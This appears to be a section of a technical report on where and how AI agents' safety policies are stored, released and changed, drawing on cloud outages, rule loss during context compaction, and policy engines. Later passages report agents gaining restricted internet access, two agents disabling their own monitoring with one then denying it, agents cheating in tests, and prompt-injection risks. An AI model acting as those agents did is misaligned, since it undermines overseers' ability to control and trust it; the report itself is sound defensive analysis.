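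There appears to be no public count of agent misconfigurations. The Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 ranking puts the compromise of AI systems sixth, but this ranking is again based on experts' concerns, not a count of incidents. Without a count, neither side can show that its design would prevent most badly set limits. The cloud evidence makes it hard to argue that making policies immutable at runtime would be enough on its own, since reviewed files contain plenty of mistakes and sound software can become dangerous even if nobody edits it.

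To settle the matter, companies would have to record more than "misconfiguration" after an incident: which setting was wrong, when it became wrong, who or what last changed it, whether anyone had reviewed the change, and how long it took to notice. A shop that logs the policy version behind every refund already has much of this information, and could work out how many of its own incidents would have been prevented by making the policy immutable at runtime.

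## Whether fast policy changes prevent more harm than they cause

Many of the bad settings in the cloud record stayed in place for months before anyone fixed them. A central policy service creates a different danger, because a bad setting can reach every agent within seconds. Google and Cloudflare both built systems that change settings worldwide almost instantly, and in 2025 three mistakes that spread this way caused large outages. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Google and Cloudflare published accounts detailed enough to show why they wanted fast changes, what harm the speed caused, and how much speed they needed.

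### Blank fields at Google

Every request to Google Cloud passes through a system called Service Control, which checks whether the customer is authorized and within its quota, the amount of a service it may use. It does much the same job for Google's customers as a policy engine does for the shop's agents. Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes how it failed:

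1. On May 29, 2025, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it one region at a time. Nothing went wrong, because the faulty part of the code would run only when a certain kind of policy change arrived.
2. On June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. The database copied it worldwide within seconds.
3. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, ran the faulty code for the first time and crashed. It restarted, read the same data and crashed again.
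4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had a "red button" that could turn off the new checks, but they needed about 25 minutes from the start of the outage to get it ready and 40 to finish applying it.
5. In some large regions, the restarting programs all queried the database at once and overloaded it. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Google released the code region by region, but this couldn't reveal the fault because no region had a policy that triggered it. The policy that did trigger it then went to every region at once. The shop could make the same mistake by testing a new gift-card rule on a few conversations in which nobody asks for a gift card.

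The blank fields had different effects in different places. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the internet-monitoring company's outside measurements, found steady "unauthorized" errors at Spotify and timeouts and crashes elsewhere. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control kept running and treated a blank field as "no permissions". Similarly, a blank refund limit could be treated as zero or as no limit, or could cause a crash, depending on the code. The shop should find out which before it relies on the engine.

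### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for websites. One of its products scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, so that customers can block bots. The model that calculates the scores uses a list of traits stored in a file. Bot operators change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

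On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare engineers were gradually changing permissions on the database that supplied this file (Cloudflare, 2025). The new permissions caused a query to return duplicate traits, which more than doubled the file's size. The software that read the file normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit. The newer version of Cloudflare's software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people.

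Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each new file could be good or bad. The network recovered and failed again, so engineers suspected an attack. They restored an earlier file at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, though Cloudflare later said the outage lasted two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare's planned improvements included more global kill switches, which turn off a faulty feature everywhere.

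Seventeen days later, a kill switch caused the next outage. Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from React2Shell, the flaw that intruders were using to install cryptocurrency miners. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers began to raise the amount of each request that its firewall examines from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and they released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds.

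The kill switch skipped the tool's test rules, as intended. But a later step in the program tried to read a result from those rules and produced an error because there was none. The bug had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had used the kill switch on this type of rule before. Websites that used both the older software and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules returned errors until engineers reversed the change. These websites accounted for about 28 percent of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare serves.

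| Outage | What reached every region or server | Time until staff or automated checks noticed | Time until main recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 12 | policy data with blank fields | within 2 minutes | 40 minutes to apply the fix, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one region |
| Cloudflare, November 18 | an oversized data file | 3 to 11 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, December 5 | a switch that turned off a test tool | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |

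The November range is wide because Cloudflare gives two different times for the start of the outage.

### Why the fast path existed

Cloudflare had good reason for a fast path for deploying changes, because a defense that takes a day to arrive is nearly useless against a new kind of bot attack that spreads within minutes. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's recovery plan from December, calls this speed "a feature" but concedes that near-instant deployment, although useful in many cases, is "rarely necessary".

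The three outages support that concession, because none of the damaging changes was an urgent fix. In December, the urgent change was the larger inspection limit, which went out gradually. The damage came from turning off the test tool, which could have waited. In November, the bad file was a routine refresh. Google's report doesn't mention any emergency behind its policy change, only that quota management is global. In *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, an engineer's commentary on that report, Congdon (2025) guesses that Google had a business requirement to change quotas worldwide within a short time, and suggests that Google reconsider that requirement.

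Fast delivery also didn't ensure fast recovery. In December, the faulty setting reached the whole network within about a minute, but engineers took more than 20 minutes to identify and reverse it. Cloudflare admits in its plan that in both outages its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings either, because the login page depended on a product that had failed. If the shop's supervisor has to log in through the policy service, a bad rule could likewise prevent the supervisor from logging in to remove it.

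### A break-even sum

Whether a fast channel is worth having depends on how many urgent fixes it delivers, how much time it saves on each, and how often it spreads a mistake. All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose a company makes 10 urgent fixes a year, the fast channel delivers each one 2 hours sooner than a staged release would, and each hour of delay costs $5,000:

10 fixes × 2 hours × $5,000 = $100,000 saved

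If a bad push costs $20,000, five of them cancel the savings:

5 bad pushes × $20,000 = $100,000 lost

Suppose the company sends 500 changes a year through the fast channel and 1 percent of them go wrong, which gives the five bad pushes. Each change then has an expected cost of $200. The 10 urgent fixes save $10,000 each, so they are well worth sending quickly. The other 490 changes gain nothing by arriving sooner, and their expected cost totals $98,000. If the company moves them to a staged release that catches their faults, it keeps the $100,000 in savings and loses only about $2,000 a year to bad pushes.

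Most of the harm in this example comes from using the fast channel for changes that could wait, as Cloudflare did with its test tool. So besides keeping or removing the fast channel, the company should consider limiting it to urgent changes.

This calculation also depends on how much longer a staged release takes than the fast channel. If the difference is 20 minutes instead of 2 hours, the fast channel saves only about $16,700 a year, and a single bad push outweighs that saving. This strengthens the case for immutable policies if the team can redeploy in minutes.

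The average cost of a bad push is hard to estimate because disasters are rare. A $2 million outage once every ten years adds $200,000 a year to the expected cost, twice what the fast channel saves, but a company could use the channel for nine years without seeing such an outage.

An hour's delay in correcting a refund agent could cost a shop far more than $5,000. If the agent issues one mistaken $900 refund a minute, the hour costs $54,000. The shop should use its own figures in this calculation and count only the time between noticing a problem and correcting it.

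### Releasing settings in stages

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to employees, then to free customers, then to a growing share of everyone else. If a health check failed at any stage, the system automatically restored the old version. Configuration changes had skipped this process. In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished extending the process to configuration "in most cases", so some changes still go out instantly.

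The new system, called Snapstone, packages a configuration change and releases it gradually. The team responsible for a service defines what counts as healthy, how quickly the release can expand and what happens if it fails. Snapstone can handle a data file like the one that failed in November or a single switch like the one that failed in December. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a bad change to one copy doesn't affect the others. Staged releases can be frequent, as the system that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare started more than 50 in one week.

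Cloudflare expects that if the November file went out today, the system would detect the failure while it affected only a small percentage of traffic. This remains a prediction, because the announcement doesn't include a count of the bad changes Snapstone has stopped, but the times in the table make it plausible. Each outage was noticed within 11 minutes, so a first stage of 15 minutes would probably have exposed all three faults if it included a region or server where the fault could occur.

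Such a stage costs little, even for urgent changes. In the invented example, delaying each of the 10 urgent fixes by 15 minutes costs $12,500 a year. The stage roughly pays for itself if it limits the damage from one $20,000 push to a small share of customers, and clearly does if it limits the damage from two.

A safety limit that is too loose is harder to detect than the crashes in Cloudflare's outages because it produces no errors. If the shop raises its refund limit to $1,000 by mistake, the engine still answers every request promptly and customers have no reason to complain. A health check that counts errors would pass the change at every stage. The shop needs to measure what the policy is supposed to control, such as the total refunded per hour, the largest refund, and how often a refund exceeds the price on the order.

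Those measurements take longer to reveal a fault than an error count does. Suppose the shop applies the mistaken limit to 5 percent of conversations, and that applying it to all of them would let fraudsters collect 60 refunds an hour, at $900 each. About three an hour would occur in the small group. If the claims arrive at random, the chance of seeing at least one is about 63 percent after 20 minutes and 95 percent after an hour. Waiting an hour costs about $2,700, compared with $54,000 if the limit had gone to everyone. A shop with less fraud would need a longer stage but would lose less per hour of waiting.

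The shop could shorten the wait by sending its own test requests to the new policy. A single $900 claim for a $60 kettle would reveal the mistake immediately. Tests like this can also catch the kind of problem that Google's region-by-region release missed because the dangerous case never came up by chance. But they only cover cases that someone thought to test, and real customers are more likely to produce unforeseen ones.

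### What to do when the rules themselves fail

No release method catches every fault, so Cloudflare also changed how its software handles errors. The software now falls back to the last working configuration when it can. If none is available, each service either keeps running with reduced protection (fails open) or stops (fails closed), whichever is better for that service. Cloudflare chose to have bot detection fail open, because some extra bots harm websites less than going offline does.

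Google also promised to make Service Control fail open. That is reasonable for quota checks, since a customer who exceeds its quota for an hour mostly uses some of Google's capacity, but it would be reckless for authorization checks, where failing open could let one customer read another's data. Google's report doesn't specify which checks the promise covers. Congdon supports failing open only if it is done in "well-considered" ways.

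An agent's safety rules should usually follow Cloudflare's order up to the last step, then fail closed for any action that could do serious harm. For example, the refund agent could use its old rules until they expire, then pass refund requests to staff.

Failing stale, or keeping the old rule when an update fails to load, is dangerous when the update tightens a rule, as with the mistyped correction in DefenseClaw. Slightly outdated bot scores do little harm for an hour, but an outdated refund limit keeps allowing the losses that the update was meant to stop. An update that tightens a limit should therefore come with a label that makes the agent suspend the affected tool if it can't load the new rule. Because the agent may be unable to open the rule file, the label must be sent separately.

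Cloudflare's older software did something worse than stopping, ignoring the bot check or using an old file. It gave everyone a score of zero, and customers' rules acted on that score as if it were genuine. The shop's fraud detector could fail in the same way by returning a default score that the refund rule treats as "safe". The detector should instead return an explicit error, and the rule should deny the refund when it receives that error.

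### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

As a compromise, the AAM/5C design lets operators tighten a policy immediately but requires further approval before they loosen it. This suits the refund agent because the shop can pay a wrongly denied refund later, but it will probably never recover $900 from a fraudster. An intruder who gets into the policy service can only make the agent stricter, unless a second person approves loosening the policy.

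However, tightening isn't always safe. Google's new code added quota checks, arguably a tightening, and blocked legitimate requests around the world. The harm from a denial depends on the agent's job. A shop can go an hour without automatic refunds, but a hospital might not be able to go that long without an agent that orders urgent supplies. For that agent, a rule that blocks all orders is at least as dangerous as one that permits too many.

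Undoing a bad tightening means loosening the policy, so a strict version of the compromise would delay emergency repairs. Google's red button restored service by turning off the new checks, and under that rule engineers would have needed a slow approval to press it. Similarly, if a supervisor at the shop accidentally blocked every refund, undoing the mistake would have to wait for a second signature.

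If the shop made an exception for returning to a recently approved version, an intruder could use it to undo a safety fix. For example, if the supervisor lowered the limit from $1,000 to $100 because of fraud, the intruder could restore the $1,000 limit because that version was recently approved. The shop would have to record why it replaced each version and allow a fast return only when the change was a mistake, and never to a version it withdrew as unsafe.

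Many changes don't clearly tighten or loosen a policy. A new rule might lower the limit for gift cards and raise it for bank cards. The shop could use Cedar's analysis to find any new permissions, then either treat the whole change as a loosening or split it in two. But the analysis covers only the rules. Forbidding the agent to read order records narrows its permissions, but may also break a fraud check that relies on those records. If the shop blocks the refund tool, the agent might issue store vouchers instead. When Cloudflare turned off test rules that protected nobody, no customer's protection changed, but the change still caused an outage.

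So the direction of a change is a reasonable guide to how many people should approve it, but even a stricter rule should go through a short test stage first. If the shop tries a lower limit on 5 percent of conversations for 15 minutes while fraudsters collect a refund a minute, it loses about $12,800 through the other 95 percent. It can avoid most of that loss by switching off all refunds during the test.

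### Stopping an agent without editing its rules

Turning off a tool or an agent is a single, fixed operation that engineers can test in advance. Editing its policy introduces a new value, which somebody can mistype, and produces a combination of rules that may never have run together.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company controls its most advanced models from training to release. One of the company's tools is a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and it halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Output also stops if the system goes down.

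OpenAI cuts off output in the systems that run the models, so the stop works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into their own program, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system that checks whether a job may continue caches its previous answer for a short time. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

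The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. In September 2026, a research agent at OpenAI gained limited internet access despite the company's restrictions. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but more than two hours passed before the company stopped the job. The shop could shorten this kind of delay by letting certain alarms, such as one for a sudden jump in the total paid, stop refunds automatically. A false alarm would then send honest customers to staff, so the alarm threshold should depend on how many refunds staff can handle.

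OpenAI's choice to fail closed also suits research better than some deployed work. An interrupted experiment can usually wait, but a fault in a central stop system for customer-facing agents would interrupt service to every customer at once. The shop could block refunds whenever the agent loses contact with the stop system, but still let the agent answer simple questions.

Stopping the model's output doesn't cancel a payment that the harness has already sent. Suppose the agent refunds a customer but is stopped before it marks the order as refunded. After the restart, it might refund the order again. The payment system needs to reject a second refund for the same order, and the shop should block new calls at the gateway as well as halting the model.

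A kill switch is software and can fail. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used a kill switch on the one type of rule it didn't work on. Congdon concludes from Google's outage that kill switches are "necessary but not sufficient". Google's switch took 40 minutes to apply, even though engineers had built it before the outage. The shop could build a separate switch for each tool into the reviewed release, so that a supervisor chooses only between states the team has already tested. It should try each switch on a test agent whenever it adds a tool, and measure how long refunds continue after the switch is used.

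## Where a policy must be kept to bind the agent

Switching off the refund tool works even if nothing in the model's context mentions it. A written instruction such as "never refund more than $100" works only if it is still in the model's context when the model decides, and the model interprets it correctly and follows it. Even if the shop signs the file containing the instruction and mounts it read-only, the agent may still request a $900 refund. So the shop needs to know what will apply a rule before deciding whether to make it immutable.

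### Three places for the same limit

The shop can give the limit to the model as text, put a check in the harness, or enforce the limit outside the agent's process, as AWS does with AgentCore's gateway.

| | Text the model reads | Check in the harness | Enforcement outside the agent's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | system prompt, instruction file | code that runs before each tool call | gateway with a policy engine, sandbox |
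| What can alter the rule | anyone who can edit the file, a summary of the conversation, a hidden instruction that contradicts it | developers, or an agent that can edit the harness's files | administrators, or an intruder with their access |
| What happens if the rule disappears | the model falls back on its training, and no error appears | the call goes ahead, unless the harness denies by default | the engine blocks or allows more, depending on the rule |
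| What it can express | anything a person can put into words | conditions on a tool call that code can test | conditions on amounts, files and addresses, and in some engines on earlier actions |

A harness check is ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on the model's attention. But it runs alongside the agent, and a programming agent that can edit the harness's settings may be able to remove it. A check on a command may also not cover everything the command does. If the agent asks to run a script called cleanup.py, the name gives little information about which files the script will delete. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes one way to check what a script does as it runs. Scripts are written in a language with no built-in access to the computer, and every operation they attempt must pass a Cedar policy.

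An outside engine can lose a rule too. If someone deletes the shop's rule permitting refunds up to $100, Cedar denies every refund and the shop soon notices. If someone deletes the rule forbidding gift-card refunds, Cedar starts allowing them and everything seems to work, so the shop should guard its forbid rules most closely.

### Who writes the rule and what enforces it

Wang and colleagues' review of agent security examined how firmly existing systems enforce their policies. It covered 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins, up to April 2026. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the papers and systems and agreed on a set of categories. One of them then classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the results. They relied on public documents for the products, so they may have missed internal safeguards.

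A review found that 5 of 14 policy layers in production relied on the model to comply. One product can have several layers, such as Claude Code's instruction files and blocked commands. None of the 13 academic proposals for writing policies relied on the model's compliance. The review counted 7 that used deterministic engines, which apply rules without consulting a model, but it names 8, so these counts are approximate.

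Wang and colleagues also found that how firmly a system enforces a rule correlates with who wrote it. End users tend to write in ordinary language, which only the model enforces, while developers write configuration files and code that an engine can apply. Enforcement by the operating system is the strongest and usually requires an administrator.

Their own examples suggest that a rule's form matters more than who wrote it. They attribute four production layers to end users, and software enforces two of these: Claude Code's blocked commands and the permission flags in GitHub's Copilot. If the shop's supervisor types "no gift cards today" into a prompt, the rule depends on the model to follow it, but software enforces the rule if the supervisor instead ticks a box that adds it as a Cedar rule.

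Software can also translate ordinary language into enforceable rules, as VeriGuard does and as AWS offers for Cedar, but the translation may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite a system called AgentSpec, whose automatic rule generation missed nearly 30 percent of the necessary constraints.

### How an unchanged file can leave the agent without its rule

Before each step, the harness assembles the context, the text that the model will receive, which normally includes the system prompt, the conversation and the results of tool calls. When a long job approaches the context's maximum size, many harnesses use a model to summarize the work so far, then replace the history with the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary omits a safety rule, the model no longer has that rule, even though the rule file on disk still has the right hash.

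*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to get approval before it deletes emails. The summary of their conversation omits this condition and lists the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. Summaries in this study's tests kept only 17 percent of users' constraints on average, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

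Most of those tests used weaker, openly available models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger ones on a task where the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules, including a ban on using the internet. The rules were in the first message, and the harness's prompt explicitly told the model to keep any constraints in its summaries. The first summary still omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule doesn't come back. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 rules on average, while Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

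Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which users gave 269 instructions before the conversation was summarized. The summaries kept 81 percent of the instructions overall, but they lost 37 percent of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6 percent of those about what to build. An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. In the shop, a summary would probably keep "process the March returns" but might drop "leave gift cards to me."

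Whether a rule survives depends heavily on where the harness puts it. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes three ways a rule can fail on its way to the model. Eviction removes the rule from the context. Weakening makes it vaguer, so "no gift-card refund unless a manager has approved the order" might become "be careful with gift cards". Misbinding keeps the words but attaches them to the wrong thing, for example if "the order" now means another customer's order.

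To measure survival, Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent toolkits. The AutoGen recordings provided 1,672 decision points from 90 customer-service tasks, and the OpenHands recordings 324 from five programming conversations. The test placed a rule either in protected system text or in an early ordinary message, then applied one of the toolkit's methods for limiting the history. It repeated this at different levels of pressure:

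pressure = tokens of other material ÷ tokens of space available for it

At a pressure of 1, the material exactly fills the space. The table gives the share of cases in which the rule survived intact:

| Where the rule was, and how the toolkit limited the history | Pressure 0.5 | Pressure 1 | Pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected text, AutoGen with a token limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary message, AutoGen with a token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% |
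| Ordinary message, AutoGen keeping the beginning and end | 43% | 15% | 0% |
| Protected text, OpenHands dropping older events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary message, OpenHands dropping older events | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary message, OpenHands summarizing | 100% | 0% | 0% |

This is good evidence for keeping rules in protected text, but it doesn't show how often deployed agents lose them. The original recordings never exceeded a pressure of 0.113, so Santos-Grueiro had to raise it artificially.

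Losing a rule also doesn't always lead to a violation. In another test, Santos-Grueiro ran five models a total of 90 times with a harmful tool available. The harness had removed or damaged the rule in 20 of these runs, yet no model tried to do anything forbidden. With only 20 runs, a true violation rate of 14 percent would still produce no violations about one time in twenty. The tool descriptions also contained hints about the policy. A model may avoid deleting files because that is obviously risky, but it can't infer that the shop's limit is $100 rather than $150.

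A model can also break a rule that is still in its context. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, agents that cheated began before the first summary, when all three rules were still in context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that a summary deletes from rules that lose influence as the conversation grows. Better summaries would help only with the deleted rules.

A summary can even create a permission. Some agents condense old conversations into long-term memories. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this made a claim appear more authoritative than its source in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. For example, "the customer says a manager promised $300" might become "the customer is owed $300". Labeling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

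Several remedies are fairly simple. The harness can extract the rules and store them separately from the summary, a method that preserved most rules in tests. It can also save space by clearing old tool results and keeping the instructions. Santos-Grueiro recommends checking before each decision that the exact text of every applicable rule fits, then sending it. In a test of 48 cases, a harness that sent the rules again without this check continued with some of them missing in 25. With the check, it stopped in those 25 cases.

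Sealing the file that contains a text rule protects only the stored copy. The harness should also check before each model call that the approved wording is in the context, for instance by comparing its hash with that of the sealed version.

### Twenty refunds of $90

An engine that checks each request separately has the same gap as a core that describes only single actions. Suppose a customer persuades the agent to refund $90 twenty times. Each request is below the $100 limit, so the engine allows them all and the shop loses $1,800. Neither sealing the limit nor moving it outside the agent helps, because the engine applies it correctly each time.

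The shop needs a rule that limits total refunds, such as no more than $300 per customer in 24 hours. The first three refunds come to $270 and pass. The fourth would raise the total to $360, so the engine denies it.

AWS's Dogwood language can express such rules. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a rule can test whether something happened within a given period, how many times it happened, how many different values appeared, or what the amounts add up to.

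The shop's rule should count refund requests rather than completed refunds, because agents can send several requests at once. In AWS's example, three $2,000 transfers arrive before any has finished. A $5,000 cap on completed transfers allows all three because the total is still zero, while a cap on requested transfers denies the third. If the shop counts requests, however, a refund that fails at the payment company may still use up part of an honest customer's allowance.

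The limit on the session total should also be a forbid rule, which no permit rule can override. In the AWS post that HKU SPACE AI Hub copied, a bank's agent may trade up to $60,000 per session and must have a recent price quote. The post writes both requirements as permit rules, and one matching permit rule is enough to allow a request. If the bank used the rules together as printed, a recent quote would let a trade through even after the total had passed $60,000.

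AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session and user, and looks back no more than 24 hours. According to AWS's documentation, the shop's software generates the session ID, so the shop must make sure that the agent can't choose a new one and start with an empty history. Even then, a fraudster with twenty accounts could collect $90 through each. Only a cap on the total for the whole shop, like the daily cap in the core, would limit that loss.

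To take past actions into account, the engine must store a trustworthy log, which may contain sensitive data and can slow decisions as it grows. Cedar's analysis tool also can't compare versions of rules that use this history, so a developer could keep the $100 limit in plain Cedar, use Dogwood only for the total, and test the total with simulated sequences of refunds.

### Tether, an engine that tracks data

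Other rules depend on where data came from. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that enforces such rules on agents that run commands on a computer. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, so an engine with no memory of earlier commands would have to allow both or deny both. Tether labels the inventory as sensitive and passes the label on to any file that receives data from it. Tether therefore allows the first upload and denies the second.

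Tether runs a command to find out what it does, rather than predicting this from the command's wording. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the computer's files, records the command's calls to the operating system, and holds each network request until the policy allows it. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

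The researchers proved several properties of the engine in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Adding a permissive rule can't override an existing denial, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves the security labels unchanged. They also proved that no other rule can bypass a policy a company marks as "required", so these policies form a fixed core. For the policy used in their tests, they proved seven further guarantees that hold over any number of actions, including that secret data never enters the agent's context.

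The proofs assume that Tether correctly translates operating-system calls into actions such as "copy" and "upload". The researchers tested this translation with randomly generated sequences of file operations and with an AI attacker. The attacker succeeded 40 percent of the time against an early version and never against the third.

They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which agents do software work, sometimes with a hidden harmful goal. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews each action. In one version, the reviewing model also received Tether's policy as text:

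| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

This is the most direct comparison here between an engine applying a policy and a model reading the same policy. The model missed 37 attacks, partly because it was inconsistent about which internet addresses the policy allowed. But it blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether.

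The comparison favors Tether in two ways. It includes only runs whose actions Tether can trace, which leaves out databases and programs that keep running in the background. The researchers also refined their policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so a company with a new policy should expect more mistakes. Most of Tether's false alarms came from unrequested edits to protected files, and others came from searches that opened every file on the computer, including secret ones.

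Sistla and colleagues give no figure for Tether's overhead, saying only that their tracing tool slowed the experiments and that faster tools exist. Tether also can't yet count actions or limit their rate, so it wouldn't stop the twenty refunds. It would suit the agent that maintains the shop's servers better than the one that pays customers.

### Duties that an engine cannot check

People who keep some rules in text reply that much of what a company wants from an agent can't be written as "allow" or "deny" rules. The shop may want its agent to be patient with an upset customer, to avoid accusing anyone of fraud, and to judge whether a photograph really shows a broken kettle. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to delete all temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which a list of forbidden commands can't capture.

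Tether's tests support this reply. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other require a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make. For example, an agent might put harmful code into a file it has permission to edit.

The shop can often split such a duty. The model judges the photograph, while the engine makes sure that a photograph exists, that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid, and that the customer's total stays under $300. If the model misjudges the photograph, the shop loses at most $100 on that refund. The engine can't limit the damage from a tactless reply in this way, but such a reply usually does less harm than an unlimited refund.

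*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a framework with contributors from AWS, Google, Meta and other companies, tries to make rules in text more dependable. Developers write "codified policies" in ordinary or formal language, and test and version them like code. The framework inserts the policies into the context between special tags, either through a template for each request or in the system prompt. Other tags mark messages from users and tools as untrusted. Versioning makes it clear which form of a rule the model should have received, and the template offers some protection against eviction because it adds the policies to each request.

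The model still has to follow the rule. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret a policy differently or comply only in part, and that small models may not reason well enough to apply it. They report no experiments, so their work does not show how much the tags help. For firmer limits, A2AS has "behavior certificates" that list the tools and files an agent may use. Ordinary code enforces these certificates.

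One of their examples shows where to draw the line between the two. Under its policy, an email assistant must not process messages labeled "Confidential". The assistant's tool returns the contents of 1,337 emails, ten of them confidential, and the model leaves those ten out of its report. By then, the confidential text is already in the context, where a hidden instruction in another email could cause the model to reveal it. Ordinary software can check the label, so a filter outside the model could have removed the ten emails first and left the model to decide what to report from the rest.

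## Who may change a policy

Keeping a rule outside the model protects it from the model, but someone still has to be able to change the rule. Anyone who can correct the shop's $100 limit can also make it worse. Four parties might have this power, which engineers call write access: the agent, the person using it, the organization that deploys it, and the company that developed the model.

Different parties can be allowed to make different kinds of changes. A change can tighten a rule so that the agent may do less, loosen it so that the agent may do more, or suspend it for a limited time, as when a supervisor lifts the ban on gift-card refunds for an afternoon. Stopping the agent is a separate power because it changes no rules.

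### The agent

An agent is often the first to run into a bad rule. If the shop starts selling in Canada and forgets to allow refunds in Canadian dollars, the policy blocks the agent on the first Canadian return, perhaps days before anybody reads the log. The agent may also draft a narrower correction than a busy supervisor would. In OpenShell, for example, agents can propose rules that apply to a single folder.

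The shop can get most of this benefit by letting the agent propose changes. An agent with write access could also act on a mistaken belief about what people have allowed. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two agents had weakened their own monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission, and that one later denied it.

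A filter for hidden attacks would have found nothing suspicious in routine instructions. The misreading had consequences because the agents' accounts allowed them to change the monitoring. Without that access, the same mistake would probably have ended in a refused request. The denial also means a company can't rely on asking an agent what it changed, so the record has to come from the system that stores the policy.

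OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests of whether they tend to evade it. ABC News reports that the company suggests the behavior may be a harmless kind of over-persistence, but has said publicly that it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". Two incidents are also too few to show how often agents do this. The shop can remove its agent's write access without knowing the cause or the frequency.

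Least privilege is an old principle in computer security. SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, applies it to programs as well as people, so each should have only the access its task requires. The catalog also directs organizations to prevent unauthorized users from disabling or altering security controls. A refund agent needs to read its limit, or at least receive the engine's answer, but its job doesn't require editing the limit.

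Letting an agent tighten its own rules is less risky than letting it loosen them. After reading a suspicious attachment, the refund agent could give up the refund tool for the rest of that conversation, and the worst result would be one customer waiting for staff. But if it could tighten the rules for every conversation, a customer might persuade it to stop all refunds by inventing a story about a wave of fraud.

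An agent that can only propose policy changes may still get a bad one through if the person approving them has stopped reading them. A supervisor who has approved 200 proposals in a row may have a very good agent or may be clicking without looking. The company using the agent can find out by occasionally adding a proposal that the supervisor should reject, and making sure it can't take effect even if approved.

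### The agent's user

Whether a user should be able to change the policy depends on who the user is. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a personal computer knows which folders the agent needs and suffers if it deletes the wrong one. Most of the production systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed let people configure the agent's scope. If they couldn't, the vendor would have to guess what each job requires, and its guess would be too loose for some users and too strict for others.

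The refund agent's user is a customer who may be trying to cheat the shop. NIST warns that if a program has more privileges than the person using it, that person may indirectly gain those privileges. A refund agent always creates this risk because it can access the payment system and the customer can't. If the agent could also edit its policy, a customer could persuade it to raise the refund limit without logging in to the policy service.

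Customers could still add restrictions to their own accounts. For example, a customer might tell the shop to send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, so that a thief with the customer's password can't redirect the money. Removing this restriction should require a separate identity check, since the thief would try to remove it first.

Employees fall between these cases. A programmer can reasonably let an agent overwrite the programmer's own draft, but shouldn't be able to let it read the company's customer database, because any harm would fall on other people. Claude Code's managed settings suit this arrangement because employees can still change whatever the company hasn't fixed.

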